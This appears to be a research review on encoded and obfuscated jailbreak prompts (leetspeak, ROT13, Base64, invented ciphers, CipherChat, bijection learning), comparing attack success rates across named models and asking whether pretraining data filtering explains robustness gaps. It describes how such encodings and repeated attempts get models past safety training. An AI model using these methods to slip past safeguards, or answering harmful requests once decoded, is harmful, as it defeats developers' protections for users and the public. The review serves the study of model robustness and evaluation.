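# Encoded and obfuscated jailbreak prompts, and whether pretraining data filtering explains differences in model robustness

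## Background: encodings, safety training and data filtering

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to withhold. Many jailbreaks work by persuasion or role play. Others keep the wording of the request but change how it is written, by swapping letters for digits, shifting each letter along the alphabet, or applying a standard computer encoding. A model that would refuse the request in plain English sometimes answers the altered version. An *encoded prompt* is a request rewritten with a reversible rule, such as letter substitution, so that its words no longer appear in plain form. *Obfuscated prompt* is a broader term for any request whose text has been altered but whose meaning can still be recovered, including requests with misspellings, look-alike letters or invisible characters.

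Some developers' models resist encoded and obfuscated jailbreak prompts better than others do. One explanation is that the developers of the more robust models used different filters on the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. "Filtering" can mean at least three things, each of which would affect a model's behaviour through a different mechanism.

### From raw text to chat model

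To build a chat model, developers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out material they do not want. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. By learning to predict this text, the model picks up facts, languages and skills that nobody selected individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the standard term "base model" for the result. A base model continues the text it is given, but does not reliably answer questions or refuse them.

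Models learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in training that comes after pretraining. In instruction training, the developer shows the model requests paired with good answers, and often adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Safety training uses the same methods with harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often combine the two. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) turned 75 small base models into chat models by training them on general instruction data with refusal examples mixed in, then on preferred and less preferred answers.

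After training a model, a developer may add a content guard, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are public examples. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot may therefore be testing a model and a guard together, without knowing which of them blocked a request.

Data curation could keep dangerous information out of the model. Pretraining itself does nothing to stop harmful requests, and instruction training may make the model more likely to answer them, since it teaches the model to do as users ask. Safety training teaches the model to refuse. The guard can block a request that the model would have answered, or catch the answer before it reaches the user. None of these defences is dependable alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data curation runs into labelling errors and problems of scale, training against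 known attacks works but leaves gaps, and content filters are very effective but require extra computation, and some attacks still get past them.

Encodings are a particular problem for guards because the guard, like the target model, has to decode the message. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an encoded attack can get past a guard: the guard may fail to recover the harmful content, or it may recover the content and still return "safe". More safety training can fix only the second failure, because a guard that hasn't recovered the content has nothing harmful to detect.

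### One sentence, four spellings

The table shows a harmless sample sentence from *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) in plain English and in three other forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | The sun rises in the east. |
| Leetspeak | 7h3 5un r1535 1n 7h3 3457. |
| ROT13 | Gur fha evfrf va gur rnfg. |
| Base64 | VGhlIHN1biByaXNlcyBpbiB0aGUgZWFzdC4= |

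Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. It is one case of the Caesar cipher, which shifts letters by any fixed number. Programmers use Base64 to send binary data through channels that accept only text, not to keep it secret. Base64 splits each group of three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each of these as one of 64 permitted characters. Three characters of English become four of Base64, and the 26 characters of the sample become 36, including an equals sign as padding.

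The three rules change the text to different degrees. Leetspeak and ROT13 keep the spaces and word lengths, and ROT13 turns "the" into the same three letters both times. Base64 encodes the spaces along with the letters. The opening "The" becomes "VGhl", but the later "the" is split across two groups of three characters and becomes part of "biB0aGUg". The same word therefore has several encoded forms, depending on its position.

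In each of these cases, a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces as short as a single character or as long as a word, and the language model works with these pieces rather than with letters. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats until it has a vocabulary of about 128,000 to 262,000 units in current models. A string gets its own token only if it appeared often enough in that body of text.

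Every word in the plain English sample sentence is common, so a modern tokeniser will usually use about one token for each, plus one for the full stop. Hardly anyone writes "Rnfg" or "r1535", so the tokeniser has to build them from short fragments, and in leetspeak the digits also break up the words. Base64 turns the sentence into a single unbroken run of characters, which the tokeniser splits wherever its vocabulary has a match. The exact splits vary between tokenisers.

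Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, measured how encoding changes the number of characters per token. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. The same passage under a Caesar shift of three took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. They then applied five encodings to roughly 20,000 English prompts and looked for the number of characters per token that best separated plain text from encoded text. This threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 for the four tokenisers they tried.

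Fragmentation makes encoded text harder for a model to read. The token for "east" appears in many pretraining sentences, and the model learns what tends to surround it. It does not learn this for the fragments of "rnfg", so it can use them only if it has also learned how they map back to English. Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a string made from two symbols, is an extreme case. Maskey and colleagues report that it multiplies the number of tokens by nearly eight and that all five models they tested failed to read it, even though its rule is simple.

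### Surface changes, known encodings and invented ciphers

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts obfuscations by the unit that changes, which can be single characters (ROT13, Morse code), words (Pig Latin, or a synonym in place of a sensitive term) or the whole prompt (translation into another language). *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts ciphers by familiarity into common, uncommon and novel. Familiarity is the more useful guide for a question about training data, because it bears on how the model could have learned to read the text. Sorting by familiarity suggests three classes.

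*Surface changes* leave most of a word's shape intact. They include misspellings, lookalike letters from another alphabet, and invisible zero-width characters. A person can read such text without a key, though the tokeniser may split it quite differently from the original. Leetspeak just about fits here too, but both Handa and colleagues and Zychlinski and Kainan group it with the common ciphers, which is reasonable because it follows a more or less fixed rule.

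*Well-known encodings* such as Base64, ROT13 and Morse code follow published rules. They are common in tutorials, puzzles and computer code on the web, so a model can learn them in pretraining without anyone intending it.

*Newly invented ciphers* do not appear in the training text, so the prompt has to supply the rule and the model has to apply it. Success depends more on general reasoning ability than on memory.

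Handa and colleagues tested how well two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, decoded harmless sentences. The models recovered 45% of sentences in common ciphers, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in novel ones. This pattern is consistent with models learning encodings largely from pretraining text, though differences in cipher difficulty could produce a similar one. If models do learn encodings this way, filtering encoded text out of the corpus should matter most for well-known encodings. It could do little about invented ciphers, which were never in the corpus, or about misspellings, which no realistic filter would remove from web text.

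### Why safety training misses some requests

The standard account of jailbreaks comes from Wei and colleagues. In 2023, they proposed two ways in which safety training fails and tested attacks that exploit each one on the leading models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues call one failure mode of safety training *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Role-play attacks work this way, as do prompts with innocent-looking formatting rules that, if followed, make a refusal an unlikely continuation. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues reversed the rules in one such prompt, and GPT-4 then gave no harmful answers to any request in the test set.

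The conflict sits in the training objective itself. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 built, learned by maximising a quantity of roughly this form:

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The reward reflects what human raters prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The distance is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the developer chooses the weights β and γ. Only the reward provides a safety signal. The other two terms pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, so safety training involves a tradeoff between safety and both fluency and pretrained behaviour, and this tradeoff remains when a larger model is trained on the same objective.

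The other failure, *mismatched generalisation*, is the one that concerns encodings. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to handle inputs that its safety training never covered. It responds to those inputs as an instruction-following model with no safety training would. Base64 is the central example in *Jailbroken*. The web contains enough Base64 for a large model to learn to read it, but the examples of harmful requests used in safety training are in ordinary language.

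On this account, an encoded prompt works as a jailbreak only if the model can decode it and the model's safety training does not carry over to the encoded form. A model that cannot decode the message has no request to answer, and one whose safety training does carry over will decode the request and refuse it as it would have in English.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model in the same tests, illustrates why an encoded attack requires a model that can decode the request. Wei and colleagues classed 91% of its replies to Base64 requests as neither refusals nor answers, mostly because it had not understood the requests. GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to Base64. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, but Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor might not. In tests by Handa and colleagues a year later, GPT-4o decoded 98% of the ROT13 requests.

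Wei and colleagues used this pattern to argue for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a mechanism that cannot decode Base64 will not flag a harmful request written in it.

The models' behaviour fits this account well, and the attacks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt designed on its basis worked. But they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so the claim that safety training contained no encoded requests is an inference from behaviour, as they acknowledge. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes "a prominent hypothesis" and describes the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. It keeps the distinction and tries to make it more precise by mapping which domains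 of language each stage of training covers.

### What an attack success rate adds together

For an encoded request to yield dangerous help, the model must read the request, comply with it, and know the answer. Setting aside lucky guesses, the probability of a useful harmful answer is the product

P(reads) × P(complies, given that it reads) × P(knows, given that it reads and complies)

The usual measure of robustness, the *attack success rate*, is the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered. It is roughly the rate at which a model decodes requests multiplied by the rate at which it complies with those it decodes, so it doesn't show either rate separately. A model that decodes every encoded request and complies with a fifth of them scores 20%, and so does a model that decodes only a fifth and complies with all of those. The first model's safety training mostly carries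 over to the encoding, while the second's doesn't carry over at all, so the second model's score will rise as its decoding improves.

Results also depend on the scoring rules. Wei and colleagues kept "unclear" replies separate from refusals; a tester who combines them will count a model's failure to read the prompt as a safety success. They also counted any on-topic reply as a successful attack, even if it was inaccurate. Under that rule, the third factor does not affect the score, so a model that complies but knows nothing useful scores as badly as one that knows a great deal. Models can also read a prompt partially. Handa and colleagues noticed models that recovered only part of a sentence and inferred the rest.

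### What filtering removes, and how that could matter

The idea of filtering pretraining data is old and uncontroversial. Every developer of a large model discards a good part of the data it collects. The criteria differ, and three kinds of filter are relevant here.

*Quality filtering* removes text that looks like noise, spam or gibberish, to make the model better rather than safer. Most automatic tests can't distinguish encoded text from gibberish, so a quality filter may remove it by accident. A filter may also remove it deliberately. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using their characters-per-token measure to remove encoded and other unnatural text from training sets.

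*Toxicity filtering* removes hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful text. It targets tone and intent, and much of what it removes contains no technical information.

*Knowledge filtering* removes text on a hazardous technical subject so that the model does not learn that subject. In the best-documented example, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on a corpus from which they had removed documents on certain dangerous areas of biology. Their pipeline flags documents using a list of keywords, then uses a small classifier to determine whether each flagged document is about the hazardous subject. Most of the text a knowledge filter removes is scientific prose that a toxicity filter would keep because its language is inoffensive.

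Each kind has a natural point of contact with one factor in the product above.

Knowledge filtering limits what a model learns, and a model that never learned a dangerous procedure cannot recite it in Base64 or in English. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. If a judge counts any compliant reply as a success, the attack success rate may not reflect the protection from filtering at all.

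Quality filtering affects whether the model can read the encoding. If the filter removes nearly all Base64 from the corpus, the model may never learn it, and a Base64 request will then fail as it did on GPT-3.5, because the model can't read it. It is uncertain whether real filters remove enough Base64 to prevent a model from learning it. Encoded text can survive in sources the filter leaves alone, such as programming tutorials and source code, and a model may need only a few examples.

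Toxicity filtering, if it has any effect, changes a model's propensity to comply or refuse rather than what it knows. The direction of the effect is uncertain. A model that has read less abuse may be less inclined to produce it, but may also be worse at recognising harmful requests and therefore at refusing them. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They speculate that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not on propensities, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. This matters for jailbreaks because they class "attempted compliance with harmful requests" as a propensity, and most jailbreak tests measure compliance.

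The pairing of filters with routes is loose. A strict toxicity filter will delete some hazardous knowledge, and a quality filter will delete some abuse. The routes themselves are easier to tell apart, because they predict different behaviour:

- If a model resists because it cannot read the encoding, it will also fail on harmless sentences in that encoding, such as the one about the sun.
- If it resists because it lacks the knowledge, it will do no better when someone asks the same question in plain English with its refusals switched off.
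- If it resists because its propensity has changed, it will decode the harmless sentence correctly, have the relevant knowledge, and refuse the harmful request anyway.

Only the last of these is what most people mean by robustness. A model that cannot read Base64 loses its protection against Base64-encoded prompts once an upgraded version can read them.

### The filtering explanation in three premises

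The claim that filtering explains why some developers' models resist encoded prompts better than others combines three linked claims, all of which must be true.

1. Developers filter their pretraining data differently.
2. Filtering changes how models respond to encoded harmful requests.
3. The effect is large enough to account for the observed gaps between developers' models, once one allows for the other differences between those models.

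Developers very likely differ in how they filter pretraining data, but the differences are very hard to document. Several of the largest developers have mentioned filtering this data for harmful content, but a 2025 survey of these statements by O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what the developer removed, how, how much, or how well the filtering worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, in part because companies treat the details as trade secrets. So nobody outside the companies can rank developers by how strictly they filter and compare that ranking with one based on robustness.

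Experiments can test whether filtering pretraining data causes models to respond differently to encoded requests. The cleanest design is to train two models from scratch that differ only in the filter, give both the same safety training, and attack both with the same encoded prompts. Experiments that measure only what a model knows, or only how it responds to plain-English attacks, provide indirect evidence.

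The requirement that the effect be large enough is the hardest to meet, because developers differ in many ways besides filtering. Their models vary in how well they decode encoded prompts, their safety training covers different attacks, and only some of their products have guards. Any of these differences can produce a gap in robustness, even if the pretraining data plays no part. Wei and colleagues found that a well-known role-play attack succeeded on GPT-4 three times out of four but never on Claude v1.3, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. The two models did about equally badly on a basic Base64 attack.

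Attempts to measure how much each cause contributes to model robustness have made little progress. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, tested whether recent models do well merely because their training data included the test questions. Two older models trained directly on the questions of a popular test set became more robust, but stayed far behind the newest models. The review concludes that the remaining gains come mainly from "improved data curation, multi-stage alignment, and red-teaming processes" (red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find its faults). This conclusion is an inference by elimination and does not separate the effects of the three causes.

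Chang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining data. They compared 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering, removal of duplicates and mixing. For each recipe, they used three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed of the pretraining run. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs with different seeds, producing 150 safety-trained models. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%.

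The data evidently matter, which appears to support the filtering explanation, but there are several reasons for caution. The 95% interval around the 49% runs from 12% to 70%. A recipe includes much more than its filter, and the prompts were general jailbreaks, not specifically encoded requests. The models were also given identical safety training by design. Safety training may be the largest difference between real developers, so data could explain a much smaller share of the differences between commercial models.

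In the same experiment, the recipe influenced how often jailbreaks succeeded against a model but had little to do with which ones succeeded. Chang and colleagues scored every model on each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and correlated the scores. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for two models from different runs on the same data. It was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. The attack that worked best on one model remained the best in only 27% of comparisons with another run on the same data. If large models behave like these small ones, which nobody has shown, part of the gap between two companies' models on any single attack, including Base64, may be due to the random seed.

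## Attack tests on released models

Published success rates for encoded requests range from 0% to over 90%. For GPT-4o alone, they range from under 10% to 78%, depending on the encoding, the rest of the prompt, the judge and the number of tries. Several research teams also measured how often the model could read the encoding, which makes their success rates much more informative.

### CipherChat, 2023

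Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held whole conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in cipher, a method they named CipherChat. They drew 199 requests from each of 11 categories, such as crime and insults, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Checked against human raters in the crime category, its judgments were 96.3% accurate. With ASCII, which writes each character as its standard number, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 72.1% of English requests on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 23.7%.

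Yuan and colleagues concluded that the more powerful model was less safe, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to give valid replies in cipher, which complicates that conclusion. In their study, human annotators judged replies to 50 crime requests per cipher, marking a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4's replies were valid 94% of the time in a Caesar cipher, 86% in Morse code and 100% in ASCII. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were never valid in the Caesar cipher or Morse code, and were valid 48% of the time in ASCII.

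In the crime category, the unsafe rate for ASCII was 68.3% for GPT-4 and 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dividing each rate by the model's share of valid replies gives about 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had a lower unsafe rate because it correctly interpreted fewer of the messages, not because it was safer on those it did interpret. These estimates are rough because they combine a sample of 50 with the full set of 199 and assume that every unsafe reply was also valid.

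Anthropic's Claude 2 differed from both by giving valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe replies to none. An inability to read ASCII can't explain that result, so at least one 2023 model resisted an encoding it understood. The test can't show whether safety training, pretraining data or a content guard was responsible.

The encoding was also only part of the CipherChat attack, and it sometimes contributed very little to the score. The prompts included enciphered examples of harmful exchanges, and when Yuan and colleagues removed them, GPT-4's unsafe rate in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 6.5%. With harmless examples instead, the unsafe rate was 2.0% for ASCII, 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and 39.7% for Morse code. A version that kept the cipher framing and the harmful examples but encoded nothing scored 70.9%, about as high as the real ciphers. Harmful examples in plain English without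 the cipher framing scored only 1.0%.

### Unfamiliar and invented ciphers

In 2024, Handa and colleagues tested their attacks on four models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each prompt included a priming sentence meant to make the model more likely to answer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests the model decoded, followed by the attack success rate.

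| Encoding | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (priming sentence only) | – / 0 | – / 8 | – / 48 | – / 66 |
| Leetspeak | 92 / 24 | 92 / 48 | 72 / 44 | 6 / 72 |
| Base64 | 100 / 10 | 86 / 46 | 78 / 44 | 0 / 16 |
| ROT13 | 98 / 24 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Word reversal | 94 / 40 | 8 / 66 | 14 / 32 | 2 / 32 |
| Word substitution (invented) | 98 / 40 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 90 / 88 |
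| Two ciphers layered, best result | 92 / 78 | 0 / 32 | 8 / 46 | 0 / 46 |

GPT-4o read Base64 and the invented word-substitution cipher almost equally well, but it answered only 5 of the 50 requests in Base64 and 20 in the cipher. The difference must come mostly from how readily it complied with requests it could read. A pretraining filter that removed encoded text would affect the model's ability to read such text, so it is unlikely to explain this gap. Handa and colleagues think that developers have added the well-known encodings to their safety training. They infer this because attacks succeeded less often than in 2023, but they have no direct evidence of what the training contained.

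The results without a cipher matter as much as the others because they provide a baseline. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of the requests when they were in plain English with the priming sentence. The rate fell to 16% with Base64 and 6% with ROT13 because the model could read neither. On the ROT13 results alone, it would look like one of the safest models in the test. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% in plain English to 40% with the most effective single cipher, so the encoding does account for its successes.

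Layering two ciphers raised GPT-4o's attack success rate to 78%. The other three models could not reliably decode layered text, and layering did not make them easier to attack than the best single cipher did. Handa and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models are open to more complicated attacks.

They also tested for the reverse error by rewriting the 50 requests to keep the alarming words but make the meaning harmless. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly flagged 16% of these in the word-substitution cipher, the highest rate of any model and cipher combination. So a model sometimes refuses encoded text because of individual words it has decoded, without considering the whole sentence.

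Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, taught each model a randomly generated code within the prompt. The code was a bijection, a one-to-one mapping from letters to other letters or to numbers. The supply of such codes is almost unlimited, so a tester can retry each request with a new code each time. Huang and colleagues counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. GPT-4o-mini screened the replies, and human evaluators then removed false positives, keeping only replies that were practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific.

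The next table gives their results on the 320 requests of HarmBench, another standard test set. The last column shows how often at least one of 11 older encodings worked, including Base64, Morse code and most of the ciphers that Handa and colleagues tried.

| Model | Attempts per request | Bijection learning | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
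| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks fairly robust in the last column, but bijection learning succeeds against it more often than against the other four models. A ranking of these five models would depend on whether the tester used familiar encodings or new ones.

### Why exposure rises and falls with capability

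Suppose a tester sends 100 encoded requests to three models, and a model never gives useful help with a harmful request it can't read. The numbers here are invented.

| Case | Requests read | Requests answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 6 | 6% |
| Medium model | 90 | 54 | 54% |
| Large model | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Large model, harder cipher | 50 | 30 | 30% |

The small and medium models comply with 60% of the requests they can read. The small model misreads 90 of 100 requests, which lowers the attack's success rate from 60% to 6% but doesn't make the model more likely to refuse. If its developer improved its reading so that it understood 90 requests, and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 54%. The large model has the same 6% rate because it refuses 94 requests that it understands. The small model would decode about a tenth of harmless sentences, and the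 large model would decode all of them. On a harder cipher that its safety training doesn't cover, the large model is vulnerable again, while the small model would look perfectly safe because it couldn't read the requests.

Real models follow this pattern fairly closely. Huang and colleagues varied how much of the alphabet their codes changed and classified the failures of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The attacks succeeded most often when the codes changed an intermediate number of letters. With few letters changed, the models decoded the requests and mostly refused them, and with nearly all letters changed, they replied with repeated words or empty pleasantries.

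*MetaCipher* (2025) describes the same trade-off across 12 models, 21 ciphers and all 520 AdvBench requests. Models tend to reject requests when the cipher is too simple and misread them when it is too complicated. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports the trade-off within a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the encoding became harder over six levels, the share of requests the model could recover fell steadily, while the attack success rate rose and then fell.

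It is less certain that the peak itself gets higher as models improve. Huang and colleagues gave each model six attempts at 35 requests and found that, within the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the more capable model had the highest success rate. Their Gemini models had no peak, and success kept rising as the codes got easier. In the larger HarmBench test, however, GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini despite more attempts, and Claude 3 Opus had a lower rate than the smaller Haiku. It is safer to conclude that capability shifts the range of encodings that work on a model. Whether it also raises the peak depends on how well the model's safety training has kept up with its capability.

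Huang and colleagues doubt that mismatched generalisation explains their results. They propose instead that the model runs short of computation because it has to translate, compose an answer and judge the request at the same time. In support, they show that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fall steadily as the code gets harder. A model whose general ability declines in this way may also become worse at recognising harm.

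The overload explanation is plausible, but mismatched generalisation would produce much the same curve. Text with two or three letters changed is still close to the English of the safety examples, and it becomes less similar as more letters change. The two explanations have different implications for training data. If the model is overloaded, it could fail to refuse even with ideal safety data, and no choice of pretraining filter would obviously help.

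Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer a partial test of the overload account, because the extra steps should relieve an overloaded model. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, turning on reasoning may have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist the simplest encodings, but it made attacks more successful from the second level upwards. This is some evidence against the overload account, though reasoning may also have improved the model's decoding. Only a comparison restricted to requests the model had decoded would settle the matter.

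*MetaCipher* suggests instead that reasoning helps models resist these attacks, with clearly lower success rates for every reasoning model except DeepSeek's. But it compares different models, whose safety training also differs. Switching reasoning on and off within one model isolates the effect better, but that test covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Refusing to decode

A model can detect harm when it reads the request or when it writes the answer. Maskey and colleagues tried to measure the two separately. They asked five models only to decode messages, not to carry out any instructions in them. For each cipher, they compared accuracy on harmless text with accuracy on 100 harmful requests and on 100 harmful replies, which were the opening words of compliant answers. Lower accuracy on the harmful text would suggest that safety training had interfered with decoding.

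Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded an average of 71% of harmless texts, 46% of harmful requests and 51% of harmful replies. The figures for GPT-4o were 48%, 42% and 47%, and those for GPT-4o-mini were 36%, 19% and 18%. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded about 1% of each, which is too low for any drop to show.

These drops reflect both refusals and ordinary mistakes. Maskey and colleagues also scored the outputs with BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching runs of words. Comparing BLEU with exact match helps distinguish refusals from mistakes, because a refusal should score badly on both, while a one-word mistake fails exact match but barely lowers BLEU.

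With the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64% on harmful requests and its BLEU score fell from 1.00 to 0.65, so nearly the whole drop looks like refusal. With Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, its exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but its BLEU score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the drop in exact matches looks like small errors. GPT-4o's BLEU score on the Caesar cipher fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, so it decoded almost everything.

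Maskey and colleagues treat a refusal to decode as a fault because turning a cipher back into English causes no harm by itself. They would prefer the model to decode the request and then decline to act on it. Claude's refusals are still useful evidence of why models resist encoded jailbreaks. Claude refused to decode about a third of the harmful Caesar cipher messages but did not refuse harmless ones, so it was detecting the harmful content through the encoding. The scores are not attack success rates, because a model that decodes a harmful request in this test might still refuse to answer it.

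### Later tests on models from 2025

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran CipherChat as one of the older comparison attacks in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*. They sent the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests to 11 models, with GPT-4 as judge. OpenAI's o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 answered 0%, 1% and 3% of the requests. Seed-1.6 answered 7%, GLM-4.5 11% and GPT-4o 54%. The other five models (Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Step-2, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-v3) answered between 70% and 89%.

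An attack from 2023 therefore still worked on several recent models but not on others. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, differ by over 50 points, which is comparable to many of the gaps between companies. Xu and colleagues did not report decoding rates. GPT-5 can almost certainly read ciphers that GPT-4 read in 2023, so its 3% probably reflects refusal. The scores of Seed-1.6 and GLM-4.5 are harder to interpret without decoding rates.

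Low scores on CipherChat do not carry over to every kind of obfuscation. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports tests in which a language model recast HarmBench requests as mathematical problems. GPT-5 answered 2.5% of the original requests and between 13% and 32% of the recast ones, depending on the mathematical form. GPT-4o-mini answered 50% to 60% of the recast requests. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Flash answered the most recast requests, 58% to 67%, but it also answered 16.4% of the originals, so the encoding explains only part of its weakness.

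The most robust reasoning model in *MetaCipher*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 45% of requests in at least one of the 21 ciphers. Every model without reasoning answered more than 93%. Because these figures combine all 21 ciphers, they don't give the average success rate of a single cipher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that average would be about 2% if each of the answered requests worked in only one cipher, and 45% if each worked in all 21. *MetaCipher* reports partial overlap, so the true average is between the two.

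### How judges and repeated attempts change the rate

The simplest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This method is especially unreliable for encoded requests, because a model that decodes a request incorrectly rarely refuses it, so the judge counts its confused reply as a jailbreak.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. None of the attacks used a cipher, but one translated the requests into languages with little training text, which models may also fail to understand. That attack's success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model scored the replies for useful content. Of 50 replies examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

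The scoring rules behind the 2.7% come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The judge first decides whether the reply is a refusal, and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0. So does a reply that refuses nothing but is completely vague and unconvincing, which keyword matching would count as a full success. Nguyen and colleagues set the bar for success above 0.5.

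Decoding failures distort the two kinds of score in opposite directions, because keyword matching counts them as successful attacks and a judge that looks for useful content counts them as safe replies.

A judge that sounds stricter doesn't always give a lower success rate, either. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 37.3% with the StrongREJECT rules and 0% with a classifier. Without independent labels for the individual replies, they could not determine which judge was wrong.

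*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reduces this problem by leaving out models that cannot read the encoding. None of the open models it covers could decode ROT13, so it gives no ROT13 results, and it drops Llama 3.1 8B from the Base64 test for the same reason. Handa and colleagues also found that this model decoded no Base64, but still recorded a 16% attack success rate for it. On two Qwen2.5 models that could read Base64, about a fifth of the replies scored above 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale, a lower threshold than the one Nguyen and colleagues used.

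A model that decodes a request and complies may still give a worse answer than it would have given to the same request in plain English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that attacks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable, and identifies this as one reason earlier judges overstated success. Researchers call this loss a "jailbreak tax" and can measure it safely by applying the same attack to harmless exam questions. The falling MMLU scores in the bijection experiments are an example of the loss.

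*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compares Anthropic models of different strengths and finds that complex ciphers greatly reduce the performance of weaker models but affect stronger ones progressively less. In transcripts from three of the models answering difficult science questions, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy on the task (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore differ in how much harm a successful attack would do.

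The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks would report a false success for about a third of requests after 20 attempts, which is a good reason for the human check that Huang and colleagues added. They report that repetition more than doubled the success rate for every model, so their rates after 20 to 40 attempts are not comparable with rates from a single attempt.

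Repeated sampling can also produce "jailbreaks" without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. The ordinary test produced no successful jailbreaks, but when they sampled 100 replies to each request, half of the requests had at least one reply that counted as a success under the StrongREJECT rules. A study that tries its encoded attack many times should try the plain-English baseline just as many times.

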